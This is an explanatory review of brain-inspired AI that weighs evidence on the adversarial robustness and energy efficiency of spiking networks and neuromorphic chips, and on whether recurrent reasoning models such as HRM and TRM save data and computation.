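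This kind of robustness is hard to test. Attackers usually use the gradient to find the small changes that do the most damage, but in a spiking network they have to rely on a surrogate for it, which can mislead them just as it can mislead someone looking for an explanation. A network may then survive because the attack was badly aimed. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer attacks that take account of firing rates and spike timing succeed more often. A method published in 2025 also fits the surrogate to the voltages that occur in the running network. Earlier reports of robustness that relied on cruder surrogates are therefore somewhat suspect.

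Yu and colleagues attacked spiking networks only by moving existing spikes to slightly different times. Delaying one of two pulses by a single step can stop a leaky unit from spiking, a weakness that conventional image networks don't have in the same form. Most earlier attacks on spiking networks changed the strength or number of input spikes, and most defences guard against those changes.

On a set of hand gestures recorded by an event camera, these changes fooled the networks more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. A monitor that only counts spikes would not detect the changes, because the total stays the same. Deliberate changes could also be hard to distinguish from the small timing errors that event cameras normally make. Yu and colleagues also tried training networks on retimed examples, and conclude that current defences work poorly. Networks that received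 the number of spikes in each time bin were harder to fool than those that received only whether there were any.

The attackers in these tests had full access to the network's parameters, so the figures describe a severe case. The results show that spikes don't provide dependable protection. But the study doesn't compare spiking networks with conventional ones under equally strong attacks, so it doesn't establish which are more robust overall.

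Evidence from hardware is no easier to interpret. Sorrentino and colleagues observe that studies of neuromorphic devices often report robustness without defining what an attacker knows, can access or is trying to do. A chip that tolerates random variation in its components may still fail when an attacker chooses the variation.

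## Do spiking networks and neuromorphic chips use less energy?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as Riaz points out in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026). A single Nvidia H100 graphics processor can draw 700 watts. Brains and graphics processors do different work, so this kind of comparison, often cited in favour of neuromorphic chips, doesn't show how much energy a spiking network would save. Researchers can only measure the saving by giving a spiking network and a conventional one the same task and counting all the energy each uses, but many published estimates count only the energy used for arithmetic.

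### Where could the savings come from?

Each connection in a conventional network multiplies an incoming number by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Spikes are all the same size, so a spiking unit can skip the multiplication and add the weight whenever a spike arrives. If no spike arrives, an event-driven chip does no work for that connection. Keeping memory beside computation also shortens the distance data has to travel.

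Only one of these savings, avoiding multiplication, requires spikes. The ReLU units in a conventional network often output zero, and a suitable chip can skip those zeros. Chips for conventional networks can also place memory close to the processors.

The usual estimate uses figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips made with a 45-nanometre process. A 32-bit multiplication and addition takes about 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a 32-bit addition takes 0.9. For a spiking network,

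energy per connection = time steps × firing probability × energy per addition

With four time steps and a firing probability of 0.15, this comes to 4 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.54 picojoules, so the conventional connection uses 8.5 times as much. But engineers often run conventional networks at 8 bits or fewer with little loss of accuracy. At 8 bits, a multiplication and an addition together take about 0.23 picojoules, and an addition alone takes about 0.03.

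| Precision, conventional | Precision, spiking | Conventional (picojoules) | Spiking (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| 8-bit | 32-bit | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 0.23 | 0.018 |

The spiking network uses more than twice as much energy as the conventional one if only the conventional network is reduced to 8 bits. If both are reduced, the spiking network uses much less energy, at least for arithmetic.

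Large claimed savings often rely on the 32-bit figures in the first row. *Attacking the Spike* (2022), a study of adversarial examples, used them to estimate that conventional networks consume 1.78 to 12.61 times as much energy as spiking ones. The spiking network with the smallest saving performed about 2.87 additions for every operation in the conventional network, which gives a ratio of 4.6/(2.87 × 0.9) ≈ 1.78. *SNNLP* (2024) used a similar count to estimate a 32-fold saving for networks that classify the sentiment and emotion of text. Neither paper measured these savings on hardware.

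### Adding memory and messages

Fetching data can take far more energy than calculating with it. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) give a figure of about 1,300 picojoules for reading a 64-bit word from off-chip memory. A 32-bit weight is half that size, so fetching it takes about 650 picojoules. If every connection had to fetch its weight from off-chip memory, saving 4 picojoules of arithmetic would hardly matter. Keeping the weights on the chip avoids most of this energy use in both spiking and conventional networks.

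Spiking also adds operations that use energy. The chip has to read each unit's voltage from memory and write it back at every time step, whereas a conventional unit calculates its output once. A spike carries a single bit of information, but on many chips it travels as a separate message with its own address. The chip may also have to fetch the same weight again at a later time step.

*Joint A-SNN* (2023) included part of the energy needed to move data, assuming 10 to 100 picojoules for every 64 bits. The spiking network used slightly more energy than the conventional one to move data but less overall. The comparison again assumed that each operation in the conventional network used 4.6 picojoules, which strongly favored the spiking network.

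If only 32-bit arithmetic is counted, a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one when each connection carries fewer than 4.6/0.9 ≈ 5.1 spikes per answer on average. Stricter accounting can make that limit much lower. *Event-based optical flow on neuromorphic processor* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits from earlier hardware studies: 4.0 spikes in one by Edgar Lemaire and colleagues, 1.72 in one by Simon Davidson and Steve Furber, and 0.37 in one by Manon Dampfhoffer and colleagues. The connection in the example carries 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 spikes, which is below the first two of these limits but above the third.

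These limits differ partly because the researchers assumed different hardware. Dampfhoffer's team assumed the conventional network would run on a good chip, which skips zeros and reuses data it has already fetched. They found that memory access accounted for more than 95% of the energy, so replacing multiplications with additions saved little.

Other hardware studies also cast doubt on the energy savings claimed for spiking networks. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) modelled two chips designed for spiking networks and found savings significantly different from the usual estimates. In *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023), one convolution took 1.84 times as much energy in a conventional network as in a spiking one. But a spiking network usually processes a still image over several time steps, and if each step uses the same energy, two steps take more than the conventional convolution.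 *STEP* (2025) compared transformers and found that the spiking version used slightly less energy for computation than a low-precision conventional one, but more once memory access was included.

### How few spikes are few enough?

Yan and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by pairing each spiking network with a conventional network that has the same layout and weights. A spiking unit that can fire at each of T time steps has T + 1 possible spike counts, from 0 to T. The conventional network sends the same count as a binary number. With 15 time steps there are 16 possible counts, so a spiking unit sends up to 15 spikes where a conventional unit sends 4 bits.

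Their model charges each network roughly as follows:

spiking energy = T × s × (message + weight fetch + addition)

conventional energy = bits × transfer + weight fetch + multiplication and addition

Here s is the firing probability. The full version also includes the energy used to store voltages, lets the twin skip multiplications by zero, and lets each network send data in whichever way uses less energy.

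Their figures are for a newer 22-nanometre process, in which an addition takes about 0.054 picojoules. Sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, or 55 times as much. Sending one bit in a steady stream, with no separate address, takes 0.25 picojoules. In the example with four time steps, sending the spikes takes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 picojoules, while sending the twin's 3-bit number takes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the spiking network instead streamed one bit at every step, including the silent ones, it would use 4 × 0.25 = 1 picojoule, which is still more than the twin.

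Yan and colleagues compared a spiking network with a matching non-spiking network whose units are silent 80% of the time, using a layer where each unit has 4,096 inputs. The two networks used equal energy when the spiking units had a 29.7% probability of firing in a single time step, or 8.2% per step over three steps. With five steps and slightly different weights, the break-even probability was 5.7%. Multiplying each probability by the number of steps gives between 0.25 and 0.30 spikes per connection, not far below Dampfhoffer's 0.37. When Yan and colleagues raised or lowered the energy needed to move data by half, the five-step break-even probability ranged from 3.4% to 10.8%.

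They then recorded the activity of trained networks and fed it into the model. The table gives results for VGG16, a conventional image network converted to spikes, on the CIFAR-10 images. A ratio below 1 means the spiking version used less energy. The last column gives the ratio recalculated for a different code, in which each unit fires at most once and the spike's timing encodes the value.

| Time steps | Accuracy, counted spikes | Energy ratio, counted spikes | Energy ratio, timed spikes |
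|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 2.24 | 1.00 |

Counted spikes saved energy only with three time steps. The saving was about 1%, and accuracy was nearly nine percentage points lower than with four time steps. Timed spikes look much more promising, but Yan and colleagues calculated the energy ratios for timed spikes from the same recorded activity and didn't test the accuracy of a network that uses them. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, timed spikes saved energy with three or four time steps but not with five to eight.

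These results depend heavily on how much energy a spike takes. The 3 picojoules come from Intel's first Loihi chip, and the 0.25 from the researchers' own measurements of a different kind of on-chip link, so a spike takes 12 times as much energy per bit as steady data. At that ratio, counted spikes saved energy in only one of 12 VGG16 tests. When Yan and colleagues lowered the ratio to four, counted spikes saved energy in 11 tests, and at equal energy per bit they saved energy in all 12. A chip designer who greatly reduced the energy of spike messages could therefore reverse the conclusion. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a review of the mathematics of spiking networks, also finds that well-optimised digital hardware favours conventional networks except when there are few time steps and very few spikes. It finds more potential for spiking networks on analogue hardware.

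### Comparing like with like

A more favourable result comes from Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*. They conclude that conventional networks are more efficient only in specific circumstances, once capacity is taken into account. They measure capacity by the number of regions into which a network can divide its possible inputs. If each layer has w units, the upper limits are

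conventional network with L layers: 2^(L × w)

single-layer spiking network over T time steps: 2^(T × w)

They then divide each network's energy by the exponent. In one of their settings, the spiking network runs for 100 time steps and the conventional network has five layers. This credits the spiking network with 20 times the capacity, so it would count as more efficient even if it used 19 times as much energy.

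That probably gives spiking networks too much credit. Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the regions in small, untrained networks with the same upper limit on regions, and the number grew much faster with width in the conventional networks than in the spiking ones. Their energy model also assumes that the conventional network never skips calculations involving zeros. The thresholds they derive could still help a designer, but accuracy on a task is a better test of whether two networks are equally capable.

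Chip measurements need a common standard too. Kashif and colleagues report that developers used to publish results in different units, such as operations per second or joules per answer, on tasks that suited their own hardware. Different units can rank the same chips in opposite orders. Suppose one chip uses 1 picojoule per operation and needs a billion operations to recognise a spoken word, while another uses 5 picojoules per operation but needs only 100 million. The first chip uses a fifth as much energy per operation but twice as much per word, at 1 millijoule compared with 0.5.

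A group of universities and companies proposed NeuroBench in 2023 to try to fix this. Its tasks include control, recognising images, interpreting data from event cameras and predicting signals over time. Researchers can enter spiking networks or converted conventional ones, and run them on neuromorphic chips, graphics processors or ordinary processors. They report accuracy alongside delay, power and total energy per example, and share their code. This makes it much easier to compare a spiking network with a conventional one on the same task. But unless someone enters a well-optimised conventional network, a spiking one could score better only because the conventional one was poorly optimised.

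### Sensing and control at the edge

Edge devices, which are small devices that process their own sensor data, are the most natural use for spiking networks. An event camera's output already resembles spikes, so the network doesn't need a still image converted into spikes over many time steps. When nothing moves in front of the camera, the network has almost nothing to compute.

Xu and colleagues ran one of the fairest tests. They trained a spiking and a conventional network to estimate how objects were moving in an event camera's view, and ran both on SENECA, a digital neuromorphic processor that can skip inactive units in either kind of network. The two networks had very similar layouts and numbers of parameters, and both were trained to keep only about 5% of their units active. Each needed only one pass per answer. The spiking network used 927 microjoules and took 44.9 milliseconds, which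 was 75.2% of the conventional network's energy and 62.5% of its time.

The saving came mainly from less memory access. Each pixel had many units, and the chip had to read and write their stored values when a signal reached them. The share of active units was similar in both networks, but the spikes were concentrated on 43.5% of the pixels, while the conventional network's activity was spread over 66.5%, so the conventional network needed more memory access. A 25% saving is useful, but far smaller than the 8.5-fold saving in the usual estimate. It also covers only the processor, not the camera, and the images were small, at most 120 × 120 pixels.

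Two headlines from 2026 claim much larger savings on edge devices. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking system from the Beijing Institute of Technology that classifies emotions from electrical activity recorded on the scalp. On a reprogrammable chip, it used 2.66 microjoules per classification, 97.5% less than EEGNet, a standard conventional network for such recordings. That is a 40-fold saving, but the article also reports that sparse spikes only halved the computation compared with a dense network. Most of the saving must therefore have come from other sources, such as a smaller network, selected input features or circuits that pause when idle. Running a conventional network with the same features on the same chip would show how much the spikes contributed. On average about 35% of the units fired, each at most once, so the network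 was close to Dampfhoffer's limit of 0.37 spikes per connection.

Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* (2026) reports that a chip "solved problems using 10,000 times fewer calculations". Its designers modelled it on the cerebellum, and it responds only to unexpected signals. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it detected irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat. This could be very useful in a wearable monitor, but the 10,000-fold figure doesn't measure energy. If calculation used a tenth of a monitor's energy and the sensor and radio used the rest, cutting the calculations 10,000-fold would save just under 10% of the total. The saving could be larger if the monitor also stopped transmitting ordinary heartbeats.

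Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics processors rather than replace them. The Australian company BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic chip for low-power cameras and sensors, and operators have used event cameras in space to track debris. These uses suit the technology because interesting events are rare and power is scarce. A busy street could produce many more spikes than an empty corridor, so manufacturers should measure a device's energy use in both the busiest and the quietest conditions it will face.

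### Running language models

Language models are a harder case for spikes because so many of their units are active. In the text-classification transformers that Yan and colleagues studied, roughly 30 to 43% of units fired at each time step. With so much activity, both networks do best to send their data in a steady stream, so the energy ratio comes close to the length of the tally divided by the length of the binary number:

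energy ratio ≈ T/bits

For 15 time steps, this is 15/4 = 3.75. Yan and colleagues got almost the same result, 3.79, for a spiking version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, processing 64 sequences of 128 tokens at once. They calculated it from recorded activity and their energy model, not from measurements on a chip. With a single time step, a spiking transformer used about as much energy as its non-spiking counterpart but was less accurate than versions with more steps.

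SpikingBrain, a pair of Chinese language models from 2025 with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, shows that developers can build spiking language models at a useful size. But the models ran on graphics processors, and their energy savings are also calculated. The developers estimated savings of about 98% compared with 16-bit arithmetic and 85% compared with 8-bit arithmetic, using energy figures per operation like those in the first table. Yan's results suggest that the energy used to move data could cancel much or all of that saving on a real chip.

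In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. The model avoids the large matrix multiplications that transformers rely on. In preliminary results, they reported that it ran up to three times as fast as transformer language models on a small graphics processor meant for edge devices, and used about half the energy. This is encouraging, but the two chips ran different kinds of model, so the result doesn't show how much of the energy saving came from the chip and how much from the model's design.

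IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that runs conventional networks rather than spiking ones, has produced more striking results. It keeps all its memory beside its processors. In 2024 Rathinakumar Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM tested 16 NorthPole cards in one server on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second while drawing 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token. Each user waited less than a millisecond per token, so the system was handling up to about 28 sequences at once. NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the graphics processor with the shortest delay.

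Several features of the test favoured NorthPole. According to Kashif and colleagues, it used 4 bits for both weights and activations, while the graphics processors used 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations, so part of the saving may come from lower precision. The comparison was also made at short delays, where graphics processors are least efficient. They fetch the model's weights from separate memory for every step, and they save energy by sharing each fetch among many users, which makes each user wait longer. A data centre that can tolerate longer waits would see a smaller gap in energy use. The 672 watts cover only the 16 cards, not the rest of the server.

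Model size is another constraint. Each card holds 192 megabytes, so 16 cards hold about 3.1 gigabytes. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves room for intermediate results. A model with 70 billion parameters would take up 35 gigabytes and need at least 183 cards to hold its weights. NorthPole is still good evidence that putting memory beside computation can save a lot of energy in language models. Conventional chip designers can also adopt this approach more easily than the other two brain-inspired ways of saving energy, because it doesn't require changing how the network signals.

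### Training

Spiking networks usually take more computation to train than conventional ones. To train one directly, engineers normally record every unit's voltage at every time step and then work backwards through the whole record. Bazhenov and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as their own method, which copies weights from a trained conventional network. Their method took minutes on a laptop, but only because the training didn't involve spikes. Any energy savings from the spiking network would come when people use it.

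*SNNLP* estimates the opposite, that training a spiking network takes 60 times less energy. The two figures assume different hardware. The *SNNLP* calculation counts only the operations the network needs, which assumes that a chip can skip everything else without using any energy. Graphics processors, which most researchers use for training, can't take full advantage of scattered silent units and have to process every time step.

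Learning on a neuromorphic chip might eventually use less energy, and memristors, which store weights as electrical conductance, are one candidate for the hardware. The current through a memristor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, so the memristor multiplies the input voltage by the stored weight. If several memristors feed the same wire, their currents add up. The chip therefore doesn't have to fetch the weights, but it usually needs extra circuits to convert between digital numbers and analogue currents, and these circuits also use energy.

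New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%* reports on a new memristor from the University of Cambridge. The device switches with currents as low as 10⁻¹¹ amps, about a million times lower than some earlier oxide memristors, and can hold hundreds of distinct conductance levels. It also behaves more consistently than most, which would help with the variation that makes analogue chips hard to audit. Switching changes a memristor's weight. Low switching energy therefore matters most for a chip that learns, since one that runs a finished model mainly reads its weights.

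The 70% in the headline is a projection for computing in general. The reported evidence comes from individual devices, and a working AI system would also need converters, wiring and ordinary digital circuits. Making the material currently requires temperatures of around 700 °C, which is too hot for standard chip manufacturing. The researchers are trying to lower that temperature. Until they can put many of these devices on one chip, nobody can measure the energy needed to train a network on them.

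## Do brain-inspired architectures need less data and computation?

A brain-like design might also reduce the data or computation that AI needs on an ordinary graphics processor. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that it should. Their paper grew out of a 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop of about seventy people, mainly researchers in neuroscience, AI and robotics. They contrast the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the brain's 20 watts, and point out that a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples.

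At 20 watts, 50 gigawatt-hours would run one brain for about 285,000 years, or take some 14,000 people from birth to the age of 20. But this comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the earlier "training" done by evolution, which shaped the wiring a child starts with, as Zador and colleagues themselves stress. A company can also copy a trained model, whereas every child has to learn separately.

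Two of Zador and colleagues' proposals could work on ordinary hardware. One is to start training from a structured network instead of random weights, much as a genome gives an animal a useful brain before it learns anything. The other is to add recurrence. The cortex sends signals backwards as well as forwards, so it can process the same input several times. Zador and colleagues think current AI makes up for its lack of recurrence by stacking more layers, which wastes memory and energy. A network that reused a few layers might need fewer parameters, and perhaps fewer examples to set them. They report no experiment on either proposal, but other researchers have tested recurrence.

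### A slow module and a fast one

The best-known test is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from the cortex, where higher areas integrate information slowly and lower areas handle immediate detail. HRM has a slow module, H, and a fast module, L, each with its own stored state:

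fast state ← L(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state ← H(slow state, fast state)

The fast module updates twice, then the slow module updates once, and this cycle runs twice. Each module is a four-layer transformer, so the six updates amount to 24 layers of processing. The model then reads a complete answer from the slow state. It can keep both states and repeat the whole process to improve the answer, for up to 16 passes in total. With 16 passes, the model's eight layers of weights provide 16 × 24 = 384 layers of processing.

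During training, HRM gets a correction after every attempt, and a small extra output learns when to stop. Wang and colleagues calculate each correction from only the last update of each module. This saves memory, and they consider it more plausible for a brain than working backwards through every update.

HRM has 27 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples per task. They report a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the ARC puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. HRM also found the shortest route through 74.5% of a set of hard mazes, while the language models they tested didn't find it for any of them.

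Wang and colleagues expanded their 1,000 training examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the ARC puzzles to make up to 1,000 versions of each, and by shuffling the Sudokus in a similar way. That still saves data, since nobody had to collect the extra versions, but the model had to process them. In their abstract, they also report "nearly perfect" Sudoku performance alongside the 1,000 examples, but HRM achieved that after training on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, it solved 55% of the hard Sudokus.

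Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to real brains by measuring how many dimensions each module's activity occupies. Their formula gives 10 if the activity varies equally in ten directions and about 1 if nearly all the variation is in one. The slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. In an untrained HRM the two scores were almost equal, so the difference came from learning. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve anything.

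### Hierarchy or repetition?

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, independently tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation's researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept the rest of the system. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. The hierarchy may not explain even that gap, because HRM used more computation. The number of attempts mattered much more, since allowing a second attempt raised the score by 13 points and allowing eight doubled it.

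Wang and colleagues had made their own comparison with a transformer, which scored only 21%. But their transformer lacked the two modules as well as the repeated attempts, so the comparison couldn't show which of these mattered.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found much the same on Sudoku. They trained a recurrent transformer with a single state and roughly as many parameters as HRM, and it solved slightly more puzzles. Networks that didn't refine their answers did much worse.

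The repetition seems to help HRM mainly during training, rather than by giving it more time on each puzzle when it is tested. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 attempts and another with only one. When the first model was then limited to one attempt, it still scored over 15 points higher than the second.

Each ARC puzzle includes two or three worked examples, and HRM trains on the examples from the puzzles it will be tested on. ARC Prize also found that removing the other 560 puzzles from its training lowered its score only from 41% to 31%. During the test, HRM gets a code identifying the puzzle instead of the worked examples, and has to rely on what it learned about that code. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a person can look at the examples and try. In a sense HRM does learn a rule from two or three examples, but only through hours of training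 on altered copies of them.

### Dropping the brain

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that HRM's biological justification made it hard to tell which parts were helping. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the repetition but drops the biological justification. It has one network with two layers, while HRM has two networks with four layers each. She describes the two states as the current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times per attempt.

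Her ablations on hard Sudokus, again with 1,000 training puzzles before shuffling, separate several of the design choices:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for scratchpad and answer | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
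| TRM with corrections from the last updates only | 56.5% |

The last row weakens the biological argument most. Wang and colleagues preferred HRM's training shortcut partly because a brain might be able to do it, but TRM scores about 31 points lower with the shortcut than with ordinary backpropagation through a full round of seven updates, though the latter needs more memory. Separate networks for the two jobs also did worse than one shared network.

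TRM keeps part of HRM's design. It has two states, which work much better than one, and it updates one of them more often than the other. These ablations don't isolate the effect of the different update rates, so having a slow state and a fast state could still be useful. But the design can now be explained without reference to the cortex. Someone solving a Sudoku also keeps tentative notes separate from the answers and changes the notes more often.

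On the public ARC puzzles, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. TRM has 7 million parameters, a quarter as many as HRM, but its computation isn't reduced in the same proportion because it passes through more layers. Each attempt passes through 42 layers (3 × 7 × 2), so 16 attempts pass through 672, compared with 384 for HRM.

Training took about three days on four H100 processors. At 700 watts each, the processors could use up to 202 kilowatt-hours, enough to power a human brain for nearly 14 months. This training needed far more computation than the ARC Prize 2025 contest allowed, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

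Like HRM, TRM depends on a code that identifies each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), an independent analysis, found that replacing this code with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. Making 1,000 predictions per puzzle and voting among them added 10.75 points to the score, so a good part of the result came from extra computation during the test. TRM reached most of its accuracy at the first step of recursion, which fits ARC Prize's finding that repetition matters most in training.

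Only the benefit of repeated refinement held up in these tests. It needn't be called brain-inspired, since ARC Prize notes that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier network that also reused its layers. Reusing layers gave better results from small networks and small datasets, which supports part of what Zador and colleagues expected. But the network has to run its few layers hundreds of times, so the results don't support the hope of less computation.

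### What does a solved puzzle cost?

HRM and TRM have far fewer parameters than language models, but their costs per puzzle were similar. ARC Prize trained its own copies of TRM, and in December 2025 it published figures for other systems (ARC Prize, 2025).

| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 32% | $1.48 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | $1.76 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 2% | $1.68 |
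| TRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 6.2% | $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| NVARC, the 2025 contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |

A conventional language model solved six times as many of the harder puzzles as TRM for about the same price. The comparison is a little unfair to the small models, because HRM's cost includes its training, whereas Anthropic had already trained Claude and users pay for that only indirectly. ARC Prize also suspected that language models had been trained on a lot of ARC data, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being given it.

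NVARC is a more interesting comparison because its cheap result came from a combination of systems, including parts based on TRM. Tiny recursive networks may be more useful as components than as replacements for large models.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, was the 2025 contest's most extreme example of learning from little data, and its design was not brain-inspired. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, searching for the shortest description of its examples. With 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

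All these scores are now out of date. By July 2026, most of the recent entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* were for ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. One entry, a pair of agents called OPINE-World, scored 78.4% on the public demonstration games at a listed cost of $1,040. That score can't be compared with those in the table, because the tasks are different and the demonstration games are public. A variant of TRM was also on the leaderboard, so people are still developing the idea.

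### Voting on an object

Grid puzzles may be a poor test of the brain's advantages. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's work on the cortex, focuses on recognising physical objects instead. Its system, Monty, consists of learning modules loosely modelled on cortical columns, small vertical groups of cells that repeat across the cortex. Each module receives a small sensor's input and position, and builds a map of the object by storing what the sensor detects at each place.

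To recognise an object, a module keeps a list of possible objects and their orientations, and rules out candidates as the sensor moves. Modules also narrow the list by voting. If one sensor is on a curved handle, which could belong to a mug or a jug, and another is on a round rim, which could belong to a mug or a bowl, only the mug fits both. The candidates must also match in orientation, so a mug with its handle pointing left is ruled out if the other module's candidate has the handle pointing right.

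This design should learn quickly because it adds a new map for each new object without changing the old ones. A vision transformer, the conventional image network, usually learns through many small corrections to weights that all objects share. A fair comparison of learning speed would give the transformer the same information about the sensor's position and count any pretraining towards its total. Operation counts also might not reflect inefficiency like that of graphics processors running Gao's sparse transformers. Researchers could switch off the voting to measure how much it contributes to any advantage, as AXIOM's designers did with its information-gain term.

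### Spikes without a spiking chip

Spiking networks allow a cleaner comparison, because an engineer can replace one part of a system with a spiking version and leave the rest unchanged. Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, did this with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. In this method, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and two others, the critics, estimate how good those actions are. The researchers replaced only the actor with a spiking network. They trained ten agents of each kind at four sizes, on a consumer graphics card, to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. A score of 300 counted as success.

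| Units per hidden layer | Average score, spiking / conventional | Agents that succeeded | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 274 / 225 | 70% / 80% | 54 / 24 |
| 200 | 197 / 260 | 60% / 80% | 80 / 23 |
| 128 | 211 / 159 | 70% / 60% | 66 / 26 |
| 64 | 27 / 42 | 10% / 10% | 44 / 10 |

Hunter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scores at any size, but the scores varied too much for ten agents of each kind to support their description of the two methods as practically equivalent. With 256 units, the spiking agents could be anywhere from about 90 points worse to 190 points better, according to a rough calculation from the averages and their spread. The results show that a spiking actor can learn this task, but nothing suggests that it needs less experience to do so.

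Hunter and colleagues say the spiking agent took twice as long to train as the conventional one for the same number of episodes. The average times in their table are 61 and 21 minutes, a nearly threefold difference, perhaps partly because training could stop early and the two kinds of agent may have stopped at different points. Longer training is expected because the spiking actor runs for 16 time steps where the conventional one runs once. They didn't compare energy use because their readings were inconsistent, and they haven't yet tried a neuromorphic chip.

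### Was HRM easier to explain?

HRM's two modules seem as if they should make the model easier to explain, since one supposedly plans and the other carries out the details. Wang and colleagues showed the model's intermediate answers, which on Sudoku looked like a search that backtracks from dead ends. They left open which algorithm it uses.

Rodrigues and Kang intervened on the modules and found that, on Sudoku, the slow state holds the developing solution. Freezing it after the first step cut the proportion of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. When they swapped in the slow state from another puzzle, the answer shifted towards that puzzle's clues. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's account, in which one state holds the answer and the other is a scratchpad.

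The two states played different roles on mazes than on Sudoku. From the fifth step on, swapping in the fast state from another maze reduced the proportion of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the final step. An auditor who relied on the Sudoku results to locate HRM's solution on mazes would therefore have looked in the wrong state.

Readable features were easy to find in the states but not very informative. A linear readout predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, but deleting the direction it used had no more effect than deleting a random one, so the model didn't seem to depend on that direction. Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. The most active features aren't necessarily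 the most influential, so a better ranking might still identify a small set that matters.

Rodrigues and Kang think the hierarchy could still help interpretability, because researchers can change the two states separately. That is convenient, but they compared HRM with the single-state transformer on accuracy, not on how easy each was to explain. TRM's small size doesn't necessarily make it interpretable either, since a network with 7 million parameters that runs its layers hundreds of times is still hard to follow.

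The Polyphony Agent, a coding agent on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, is more readable and doesn't rely on brain-like wiring. It writes Python files that describe each game, including the rules it uses to plan and choose actions. A person can read and edit these files, but reading them doesn't show how the model that wrote them works. The agent scored only 19.8% on the public games.
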